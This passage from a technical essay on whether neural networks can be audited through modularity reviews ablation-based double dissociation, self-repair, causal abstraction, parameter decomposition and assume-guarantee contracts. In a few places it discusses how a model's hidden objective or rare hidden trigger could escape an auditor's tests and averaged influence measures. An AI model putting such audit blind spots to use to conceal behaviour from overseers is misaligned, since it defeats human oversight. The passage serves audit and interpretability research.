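- Rotated subspaces: Q may rotate the axes but must preserve lengths and angles.
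- Linearly transformed subspaces: Q may be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

Every reordering the method considers belongs to the wider classes, so a function that is separable by neurons is also separable by the looser standards.

To learn Q, the researchers keep the trained network fixed and record its activations on both tasks. They then train Q together with two linear readouts, one to produce task A's correct outputs from subspace A alone and the other to produce task B's from subspace B alone. This training favors a Q that puts enough information for each task in its subspace. It doesn't directly require the network to use that information, so the researchers test that separately. On new trials, they apply Q to the activations at every time step, set one subspace to zero, convert the result back to ordinary activations and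 let the network continue.

They summarise the outcome in a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the researchers remove that task's own subspace, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when they remove the other task's. The intact motion and colour networks were about 87% accurate on both tasks. Removing the motion subspace lowered motion accuracy by 36 percentage points and colour accuracy by 4. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy by 31 points and motion accuracy by 3. The index is therefore 0.31 − 0.04, or roughly 0.28 when calculated from the unrounded drops.

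That result is stronger than it looks because the networks choose between two answers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so reducing accuracy on each task to that level without harming the other task would score only 0.37. Neither reordering nor rotation scored much above zero on these networks.

### Networks trained on 11 tasks

The main experiment used recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network at each time step. Each had 256 units and learned 11 tasks from cognitive psychology with more than 95% accuracy. Saha and colleagues report in detail on one pair of tasks that share no computational requirements. "Anti" requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and "DM1" requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli.

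The researchers trained the networks with two different activation functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh flattens out at −1 and 1. In the softplus network, 74% of units varied much more on one of the two tasks than on the other, compared with only 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded that such tanh networks lacked modules.

| Level | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
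| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linearly transformed subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. Its functions were partly separable, but along directions that combine several neurons. The softplus network scored slightly lower with a general linear map than with a rotation, although every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently does not always find the best map, so a low index is weaker evidence than a high one.

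Two other pairs of tasks showed almost no dissociation, scoring at most 0.052 in either network even at the most favourable linear settings. One paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay, and the other paired it with a version in which a cue indicates which stimuli to ignore. The tasks in each pair share their core computation, a comparison, so removing it should damage both. A double dissociation between them therefore cannot detect that comparison, although an engineer might well call it a good module because both tasks reuse it.

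In vision models, Saha and colleagues trained a content subspace to group pictures of the same scene and a style subspace to group pictures in the same artistic style. They then looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in each subspace. In the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share the picture's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 when the method only reordered neurons. They used a similar method to separate grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

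This kind of retrieval shows where a researcher can find the information, but not that the model uses that subspace. The motion and colour directions, for example, were informative but not necessary. Saha and colleagues say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and see whether the model loses object recognition but keeps its judgement of texture.

### When the rest of the network compensates

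An ablated network may behave in ways the original never would. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including swapping in values from another input, move activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change. But Grant and colleagues also constructed examples in which an unnatural state activates a pathway that is inactive in normal use, and that pathway produces exactly the behaviour the researcher predicted.

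Researchers can at least measure how far an intervention moves a network's activations. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which concerns merged models, reports that its interventions moved activations by at most 60% of the natural spread between prompts. Researchers can also compare an ablation with an equally large disturbance unrelated to what the ablated part computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) makes this comparison in a vision model and reports that how much the other blocks compensated depended on what the missing block had computed, and that the size of the disturbance did not explain it.

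Compensation of this kind, known as self-repair, is a harder problem. A standard example uses GPT-2 small and the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) do much of the copying of the right name. The model scores the right name 2.57 logits higher than the wrong one, where logits are the raw scores it gives to possible next words. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads lowers that margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight other heads compensate. An auditor who saw such a small drop might conclude that the three heads hardly mattered.

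To find the backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's effect grows after the three main heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the eight backups. The best of the standard measures they took on the intact model scored 0.67. They also prove that a backup can be so inactive in an intact model that such measures cannot distinguish it from an irrelevant part, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

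Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that compensating parts are usually active all along. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting that signal, the researchers turned it down gradually from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of other parts to the verdict:

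E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at the neutral point, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Most parts showed a roughly straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would show a flat line and then a jump. Of the 81 parts tested, 52 had a reliably negative γ. These parts opposed the signal in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the GPT-2 example followed the same pattern.

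Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a part's response correlated with how closely its incoming weights matched the main neurons' outgoing weights. If they are right, an auditor could predict some compensation before removing anything. But their main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and an auditor who cannot rule out dormant backups still needs to measure again after each removal.

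Self-repair may matter less in larger models, at least for this kind of name-copying. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared models of different sizes after removing enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The rest of a model with 410 million parameters restored all of it, while a model with 12 billion parameters still had a loss of about 0.38 logits. The intact smaller model had much stronger opposition to the right name, so it had more to release, which fits the account by Ahmad and colleagues. Current frontier models are much larger than any of these, and the trend may not hold for every function.

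A double dissociation is most open to doubt in its claim that a task was spared. When accuracy on task B holds up after a part is removed, the part may have had no role in B, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. A collapse in accuracy on task A is less ambiguous, because it clearly shows that the network performs worse without the part despite any compensation.

### The function nobody tested

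The index for Anti and DM1 covers only two of the network's 11 tasks. The Anti subspace could be vital to several of the other nine, and the index would be the same. An auditor can fix this by testing the removal of each of the 11 subspaces on all 11 tasks, which takes 121 accuracy measurements. For a language model, there is no complete list of tasks to test. A hidden objective may be missing from any list an auditor uses, and a clean separation of grammar from meaning would not show where in the model that objective is.

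Removing the residual in the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87% to about 72%. Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains or supports information that the two tasks share or that exists in several copies. The two named subspaces therefore did not contain everything the two tasks relied on.

### Controls for a flexible search

A general linear map for 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so the method might create modules rather than find them. This risk grows as the map becomes more flexible. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear map can match any algorithm to a network, so finding a match would not be evidence that the network uses that algorithm. Saha and colleagues also kept whichever version of the map did best on a rough measure of dissociation during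 training, which makes controls even more important.

In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged an index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. Shuffling the labels also removed the separation of content from style in the vision model. The overlapping pairs of tasks are a harder test because their labels are real and the network does both tasks well. The method still found almost no dissociation in those pairs.

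These controls make it unlikely that the linear map creates modules that the network doesn't have, but they don't establish that the network has one correct set of subspaces. An auditor should also ask for repeated searches from different starting points, to see whether they find the same subspaces. A researcher could then fix the subspaces and, before running the test, predict which other tasks will be damaged by removing each one. Some maps for the vision model also stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so an auditor would want to know whether a little noise changes the result.

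### What a dissociation is worth in an audit

Functional modules have one clear advantage over clusters of connections. Each comes with a name for its job, because the researcher starts from a function and looks for the part it depends on. But an auditor who knows that a part is "needed for Anti" knows only which behaviour fails without it, not what signals it should send on each trial.

A module is easy to locate if it consists of whole neurons. If it is a subspace, the auditor needs a learned matrix, examples of the function and access to the model's activations to find it. This search can only find functions that someone has thought to label.

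The definition is weakest at detecting leaks, where one module affects another without going through the interface. Suppose the retina's left detector gives the wrong answer for one of its sixteen patterns whenever a certain right-hand pixel is on. It then fails on 8 of the 256 images, or about 3%. In the motion and colour networks, removing the subspace for one task lowered accuracy on the other by a similar amount, and that counted as a good dissociation. An average over trials can't show that nothing bypasses the interface, and a rare failure may be the one that matters.

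Testing the parts inside the complete network avoids some of the problems of testing a cluster alone. But the results describe a damaged network, and the remaining parts may compensate for the damage, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to normal use.

The work also grows quickly with the number of tasks. Eleven tasks make 55 pairs, and each pair needs its own search and controls. The effort may be worthwhile for an auditor with a narrow question, such as whether a developer has removed a dangerous ability. The auditor could remove the relevant part, test for the ability, look for backups and test again. To support a general claim that a model has no unwanted functions, the auditor would still have to examine everything outside the named parts.

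## Modularity as independent causal mechanisms

Ablation tests show how a damaged network behaves, whereas causal theorists define modules by what stays the same when part of a system changes. They describe a system with one equation per variable and call it modular if someone can replace any equation without changing the others. A system therefore has causal modularity if one mechanism can change without altering how the others respond to their inputs. A finding about one mechanism would then remain true after a developer changed another.

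### Replacing one equation

If L and R are the two halves of the image, three equations describe the eight-pixel retina:

l = d_left(L)

r = d_right(R)

y = l AND r

To intervene on the left detector, a researcher replaces the first equation with l = 1. The other two equations stay the same, so the output y now equals r on every image. Theorists write this intervention as do(l = 1) to distinguish it from observing that l is 1. If objects usually appear on both sides at once, observing that l is 1 makes it more likely that r is 1, but setting l to 1 has no effect on r.

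The same idea works for systems that involve chance. The probability of a complete set of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xⱼ | direct causes of xⱼ)

An intervention removes the factors of the variables it sets and leaves the other factors unchanged. The standard definition of a causal network states this as a condition on the whole system. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl prove that this definition is equivalent to one based on modularity, which deals with local parts of the system.

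### Whether all causes work this way

Some philosophers think that modularity is part of what causation means. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) defends a closely related principle, the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can tell us more about it. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects is implicitly committed to this condition.

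Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies with the example of a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so the rack must move exactly as the lever does. The lever clearly causes the rack to move, but the toaster has no separate cause that moves only the rack.

The toaster is a counterexample to the version of modularity in which every effect has its own cause. Cartwright distinguishes this from the version in which someone could replace one law and keep the others. She sees no reason to assume the second version always holds either, but she does not argue the point in her paper.

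Hausman argues in defence that the lever is only part of the cause. The complete cause also includes helping factors, such as the bolt, and the absence of disturbances, and two effects will rarely share all of these. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the device this toaster, so it is not one of the causes at work inside it. She also objects that disturbances often destroy the link between cause and effect, while the theory requires them to adjust the effect smoothly. She adds that if modularity were universal, either nobody could build a bomb that is impossible to defuse, or the steps inside such a bomb would not count as causing one another.

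Her most useful point for an auditor concerns experiments. Suppose a researcher changes x by means of some handle u, and wants to know c, the effect of x on an outcome per unit of x. The researcher observes

(change in outcome) / (change in x) = c + s

where s is the effect that u has on the outcome by other routes, per unit change in x. In a modular system s is zero. Cartwright points out that the researcher has to know s in either case, and can subtract any known value as easily as zero. Medical researchers do something similar when they cannot give a drug without also making patients feel cared for. They give the control group a dummy treatment that has the same side effect.

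In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuilt it. A second paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), adds that violations of the condition would conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. In *From metaphysics to method* (2006), Cartwright maintains that their proof is invalid. An auditor does not need to settle this dispute, because the toaster example is reason enough to check a system for modularity before relying on it.

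### Why single neurons pass trivially

Anyone with access to a neural network's activations can overwrite one of them while "the rest of the network operates as usual" (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*). Each unit's activation comes from one equation, and replacing that equation does not change any other unit's equation. Every network is therefore perfectly modular in this sense at the level of single neurons, even an untrained one with random weights.

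Self-repair does not violate this kind of modularity. When backup heads in GPT-2 small make up for three missing ones, their equations stay the same and only their inputs change. An auditor could know that every equation is stable and still be surprised by their combined behavior.

The definition is informative about a network only when someone groups its units into larger mechanisms, and most groupings are useless. For example, a researcher could pair one hidden unit from the retina's left detector with one from the right detector and replace both without changing any other equation, but the pair may depend on all eight pixels and has no function that anyone could state. In a useful grouping, the groups have little influence on each other, and each has a description much shorter than a list of its weights.

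### Measuring influence in bits

McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, wanted to measure the influence between groups in a network by counting the information that passes between them, because connection weights can be large without affecting anything. The number of values passed is also misleading. If a unit reacts only to whether its input is positive, and half of all inputs are, it receives one bit per input, however many decimal places the input has. If nine inputs in ten are positive, it receives 0.47 bits per input.

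The obvious measure is mutual information, which is the number of bits that two variables B and C have in common:

I(B : C) = Σ P(b, c) log₂ [ P(b, c) / (P(b) P(c)) ]

Mutual information fails as a measure of modularity because two parts can carry related information without communicating. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture on one track and the shadows on a completely separate one. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts rise and fall together, and the tracks have high mutual information even though no signal passes between them.

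Subtracting the information both tracks get from the input does not solve the problem. Suppose the input A is 345,789. B divides it by three to get 115,263, and C adds that result to A to get 461,052. C uses B's result, but anyone who knows A can work out B, so once A is given, B and C share no further information. The same is true of every pair of units in an ordinary network, because the input determines all their activations.

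McDougall and colleagues therefore proposed an intervention. A researcher sets B by hand to values it often takes, but chooses them without regard to the current input, and measures how C responds:

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P*(c) ]

The sum runs over all values of B and C. P(b) is how often B takes the value b in normal use, and P*(c) = Σ P(b′) P(c | do(b′)) is how often C takes the value c during the interventions. The original proposal used C's normal distribution in place of P*(c), which can make the result infinite if the interventions produce a value of C that never normally occurs. In the duck example, setting the duck count by hand doesn't change the shadow count, so the measure correctly gives an influence of zero bits.

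The measure can miss the influence of an input to an XOR gate. Let A be a fair coin flip and C = A XOR B, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they are the same. If a researcher sets B to 0, C equals A, and if the researcher sets B to 1, C is the opposite of A, so C is 1 half the time either way. P(c | do(b)) and P*(c) are therefore both ½, and the influence is ½ log₂ 1 + ½ log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though, for any given A, changing B flips C. The measure detects this only if the researcher holds A fixed. B then determines C completely, and the influence is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit.

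Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already defined a measure that allows for this. It measures the information flow from one variable to another, and can do so while "imposing" other variables, or holding them at set values. In their example, W is a fair coin flip, X and Y each copy it, and Z = X XOR Y. Z is always 0, so changing W alone never changes Z. With Y imposed, the flow from W to Z is 1 bit. They also prove that if the flow is positive, there is a path of influence that avoids the imposed variables.

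A flow of zero does not guarantee that there is no such path. Ay and Polani set B only to values it could take given the imposed variables. If B copies A and the researcher imposes A, B has just one possible value and the flow from B is zero. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, raise this objection and propose cutting the connection instead. They treat the arrow from B to C as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with random values from B's normal distribution. The strength of the arrow is the difference this makes to the behaviour of the whole system. The measures disagree when A is a fair coin flip, B copies A, and C = A XOR B:

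| Measure of the influence of B on C | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 0 |
| McDougall and colleagues, A free to vary | 0 |
| Ay and Polani, A imposed | 0 |
| McDougall and colleagues' formula, A held fixed | 1 |
| Janzing and colleagues, connection cut | 1 |

In a neural network the input determines everything, as A determines B here, so a measure for auditors has to break that link.

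McDougall and colleagues had not proved their formula correct and had tried it only on a thought experiment with coins. To turn it into a modularity score, they suggested calculating the exchange for every way of splitting a network in two, then dividing the average by the smallest value. A network of 100 neurons has about 6 × 10²⁹ such splits, so a researcher would have to sample them. McDougall and colleagues were also beginning to doubt that modules should consist of whole neurons.

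### Swapping values between inputs

Measuring influence in bits shows how much one part of a network affects another, but not what the signal means. Causal abstraction supplies a meaning by comparing the network with a simple model that has a few variables. A researcher assigns each variable to a part of the network, then checks whether intervening on the variable and intervening on its assigned part have matching effects.

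The usual test swaps internal values between inputs. For the retina, the simple model is y = l AND r, and the researcher proposes that the right detector's output unit represents r. The researcher runs the network on two images, copies that unit's activation from the second run into the first, and computes the rest of the first run with the copied value.

| Run | l | r | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
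| Image 1: object on the left only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image 2: object on the right only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image 1 with r from image 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model predicts an output of 1 after the swap. If the network also outputs 1, that is good evidence for the proposal, because the network gave 0 for each image by itself. If it still outputs 0, either the unit does not carry r or the rest of the network does not use it as the model predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the model give the same output.

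A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers often have to search for it. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, rotates a layer's activations, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with their values from another input, and rotates everything back. A training algorithm adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible. The replaced coordinates form a subspace like those of Saha and colleagues, who set theirs to zero instead.

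### When any network fits any model

A rotation is a modest kind of map. The result by Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier, that a powerful enough map can match any algorithm to any network, concerns maps that can be anything reversible. It rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every output is reachable from some state of each layer.
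- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

This works, roughly, because an unrestricted map can recover the input from any layer that still identifies it exactly, then calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can select a state of the layer that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

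The experiments went beyond the theorem by showing that the match also succeeds on networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models and the name-copying task described earlier. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet a non-linear map could align both with an algorithm for it. Models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. The one exception was on a smaller task, where an algorithm that simply copies the first input never scored much above 50%. The researchers suspect their map was not powerful enough.

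One reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can use limited data to learn a map that works on other inputs. This makes the result less damaging, but it is still a problem because the maps did work on unseen examples in other experiments.

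Another reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely, and came near 100% only after full training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that carries a causal variable in a non-linear form. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear forms, so a linear search could miss a mechanism. Linear maps are not completely safe either, because they sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity and have to decide case by case.

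An auditor can still ask for evidence that a bad map would be unlikely to produce. The same search should fail on a copy of the network with random weights, and the map should work on names, topics or formats that were not used to train it. Even then, the model might not be unique. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

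### Splitting the weights

Unlike causal abstraction, parameter decomposition doesn't need someone to propose a model first. It searches the weights for mechanisms. Bushnaq, who worked on the 2022 measure, also helped develop parameter decomposition.

The method starts from the fact that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. Layers store their weights in matrices, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

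W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming activations, V_c, and adds one pattern, U_c, to the output. If V_c is absent, the piece adds nothing. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, because networks represent more concepts than they have units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced the first method of this kind, notes that singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix, cannot separate such overlapping mechanisms.

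A matrix can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so the method needs criteria for a good decomposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. The fourth criterion, which is closest to causal modularity, is that the output on any input must stay the same when a researcher wholly or partly removes any combination of the unneeded pieces.

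The words "in any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece always adds 5 to a unit and another always subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would miss the dependence between them. Testing every combination would reveal it, because removing just one of the two shifts the unit by 5.

Nobody can try every combination, since 100 unneeded pieces have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets even without partial removal. The 2025 method tried combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead train the pieces to withstand an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination. This search can find rare failures that random sampling would miss, but it can still overlook some.

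The first methods worked only on toy models, partly because each component took as much memory as the whole network. Splitting the matrices into simple pieces made it practical to decompose larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found pieces that people could interpret from the text that activated them and how they interacted. In one layer, a piece active on some forms of verbs like "is" worked with another piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Several attention mechanisms were spread over more than one head, so studying the heads one by one would have revealed only fragments of these mechanisms. The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her".

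The researchers then used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emotions, in a way they could foresee. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because an edit based on a wrong account of the mechanism would probably have had other effects. They describe it as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

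The model is tiny by current standards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers one way to limit the work of decomposition, by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. An auditor who wanted to know how a model handles requests about weapons might not need to decompose the whole model.

### Auditing by mechanism

Locating a mechanism takes more work than locating a cluster. Causal abstraction requires a proposed causal model and a trained map. Parameter decomposition requires a long optimisation, but it can find mechanisms nobody thought to look for. Both methods require full access to the internals of the AI system.

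Causal abstraction is better than clustering or ablation at giving a part a function that an auditor can check. It compares the network with a simple model that predicts what value the part should hold on each input and what should happen when that value is swapped. Parameter decomposition provides no such predictions, so people have to infer each piece's function from examples. Neither method specifies, as a contract would, which inputs a mechanism has to handle correctly.

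Leaks are harder to rule out. In the leaky retina from the discussion of ablation, one right-hand pixel spoils one of the left detector's patterns. If every pixel is on half the time, that pixel's influence on the detector is 1 bit for the spoiled pattern and zero for the other fifteen, which averages 0.06 bits with the left-hand pixels held fixed. If the left-hand pixels vary freely and half the patterns count as objects, the influence is about 0.003 bits, which an auditor could easily take for noise. Janzing and colleagues mention an alternative, channel capacity, which measures the strongest influence a connection could have, including through values that rarely occur. They prefer the average because rare effects are hard to estimate from limited data, but an auditor looking for a hidden trigger has more reason to want the maximum.

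Causal modularity is defined so that results carry over from one setting to another, but the guarantee applies to a mechanism's equation, and auditors only test samples of its behaviour. For example, the map that failed on new names had looked perfect on the old ones. Training against an adversary should help. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that it lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole network, though the evidence so far comes from one small language model.

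The total effort may not fall. Checking the retina's right detector with every pair of images would take 256 × 256 = 65,536 swaps, while testing the whole network as a black box would take 256 runs. Swaps are worth doing only if a modest sample of them justifies confidence in a mechanism that explains a very large number of inputs, or if the auditor has to predict how the system will behave after a developer changes part of it.

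## Contracts between components

Causal modularity keeps a mechanism's responses stable but doesn't specify which responses are correct. A contract specifies the correct ones by pairing assumptions about a component's inputs with guarantees about its outputs. An auditor can then check each component separately against its contract. If every component meets its contract, and the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others, the auditor can infer that the whole system works.

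### The assume-guarantee rule

*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption and G a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if all its possible behaviours that meet A also meet G. When something breaks the assumption, the contract does not require the component to meet the guarantee (*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, 2026).

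The rule that makes separate checking valid has two premises and a conclusion:

- One component establishes A.
- Another component guarantees G whenever A holds.
- Therefore the pair guarantees G.

If one component ensures that condition A holds on every run of the pair, and the other guarantees condition G whenever A holds, then G also holds on every run, including runs that nobody has tested.

The eight-pixel retina needs three contracts:

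| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left detector | Each left-hand pixel is 0 or 1 | Output is 1 if the left half shows an object, otherwise 0 | 16 |
| Right detector | Each right-hand pixel is 0 or 1 | Output is 1 if the right half shows an object, otherwise 0 | 16 |
| Combiner | Both inputs are exactly 0 or 1 | Output is 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 | 4 |

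Every image meets the detectors' assumptions, so their outputs are guaranteed to be correct and exactly 0 or 1. This satisfies the combiner's assumption, so the 36 checks cover all 256 images.

Contracts also reduce the auditor's work after an update. A developer can replace a component with any other that assumes no more and guarantees no less. If someone installs a new left detector, the auditor repeats that detector's 16 checks but not the other 20.

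For programs that exchange messages, *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that whenever a pair of components has a property, there is an assumption about one of them that is enough to prove the property with the assume-guarantee rule. However, that assumption may have to describe the component completely. Contracts save work only when the assumption is much simpler than the component it describes.

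### Circular assumptions

When two components use each other's output, an auditor may have to check each one by assuming that the other works. In *Modular Certification*, which concerns aircraft software, Rushby (2001) warns that such reasoning is "circular and potentially unsound".

Two components that each copy the other's output both meet the contract "if the other outputs 0, this one outputs 0". If the copying is instantaneous, both may still output 1 forever, since two 1s are as consistent with copying as two 0s.

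A delay solves the problem. Suppose each component outputs 0 at step 0 and then copies what the other output one step earlier. If both outputs are 0 at step t, both are 0 at step t + 1, so by induction they are 0 forever.

Induction can show that nothing goes wrong at any step, but a guarantee that something will eventually happen needs a separate argument. For example, the same delayed components also meet the contract "if the other eventually outputs 1, this one eventually outputs 1", but neither ever outputs 1, because each does so only after the other has.

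HAMR, a set of tools for building embedded software, uses induction in this way. It checks that each producer's guarantee implies the consumer's assumption, and that the conditions at the end of each scheduling cycle restore those at its start. Circularity is not a defect in itself, since Namjoshi and Trefler show that proofs using their circular rules can be converted efficiently into non-circular ones, and back. But Maier proves in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that no circular rule of a certain strict kind can both avoid false conclusions and reach every true one. So if an auditor uses a sound rule of this kind and finds no proof, the system may still be correct.

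Language models allow this sort of induction because each word they generate depends only on the words before it, even though their output is fed back in as input, which makes a loop.

### Components that sometimes fail

Few trained components are right every time. Suppose a system has ten components, each of which errs on at most 1% of the inputs it receives in place, meaning inside the working system. If the system is correct whenever all ten are, it can fail only when at least one of them errs, so

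P(system fails) ≤ P(component 1 errs) + … + P(component 10 errs) ≤ 10 × 1% = 10%

This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one component errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If all ten components err on the same inputs, that chance is 1%.

The true failure rate can be much lower than the limit, because later components may hide an error. Suppose eight of the sixteen patterns on each side of the retina are objects, and each detector misses one of them. Each detector is wrong on 1/16 of images, so the limit is 2/16, or 32 of the 256 images. The correct answer is 1 for 8 × 8 = 64 images, and the network outputs 1 for 7 × 7 = 49 of them, so it fails on only 15. Missing an object on one side does not change the output when the other side has no object.

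Auditors usually estimate error rates from tests, so they also have to combine their confidence in the estimates. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for doing so. If tests show with confidence c₁ that one contract holds in at least a fraction p₁ of runs, and with confidence c₂ that another holds in at least p₂, then both hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs, with confidence c₁c₂. For example, if tests show with 99.9% confidence that each contract holds in at least 99% of runs, then both hold in at least 98% of runs, with 99.8% confidence. Multiplying the confidences requires the two sets of tests to be independent.

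### Small errors that grow

Adding up error rates works when each output is either right or wrong. When components pass on numbers, most outputs are slightly wrong, and later stages can magnify the error. If each stage can double an error, ten stages can magnify it by a factor of 1,024.

Each stage may also add an error of its own. If a stage multiplies the incoming error by at most L and adds at most δ, then

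error after stage k ≤ L × (error after stage k − 1) + δ

With exact inputs, δ = 0.001 and ten stages, the limit depends heavily on L:

| Most a stage can multiply an error by (L) | Largest possible final error |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.010 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 1.023 |

A contract for such a component therefore must cover its sensitivity as well as its accuracy, for example "if the input is within 0.01 of the true value, the output is within 0.02". Such bounds describe the worst case, and real errors may partly cancel. If the correct value is always a whole number and the error is below 0.5, rounding to the nearest whole number removes the error and so stops its growth.

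### Error rates depend on the inputs

The 10% limit relied on the components' error rates when running inside the system. A rate from a component's own test data may be very different, because it is an average over those data. A detector that fails on one of sixteen patterns has an error rate of 6% if the patterns are equally common in its test data, but 50% if the camera shows the failing pattern half the time.

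In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that lighting affected the accuracy of TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. A controller uses these estimates to steer. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues put these results into a simplified model of the whole system and calculated how likely the aircraft was to stray too far from the centre line. When the aircraft was very likely to start in a good position, the worst-case probability over 40 time steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the two sets of images gave 31%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

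An auditor can put an upper limit on this effect. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test data, the error rate in use is at most k times the measured rate, so a measured 1% becomes at most k%. No finite k exists if any input in use never appeared in the tests.

Mistakes by earlier components also change the inputs to later ones. In a chain, an auditor can handle this by considering the earliest error in each failed run, because the component that made it received only correct inputs. The auditor therefore needs only each component's error rate on correct inputs, provided those inputs appear in the test in the same proportions as in real use.

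A contract can state the conditions under which a component's guarantees hold, for example by guaranteeing accuracy only in bright light. Someone then has to establish that the light is bright, perhaps with a sensor. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly ties a component's guarantees to the current situation, but it tests only individual components and leaves combining their contracts to future work.

### Proofs about neural networks

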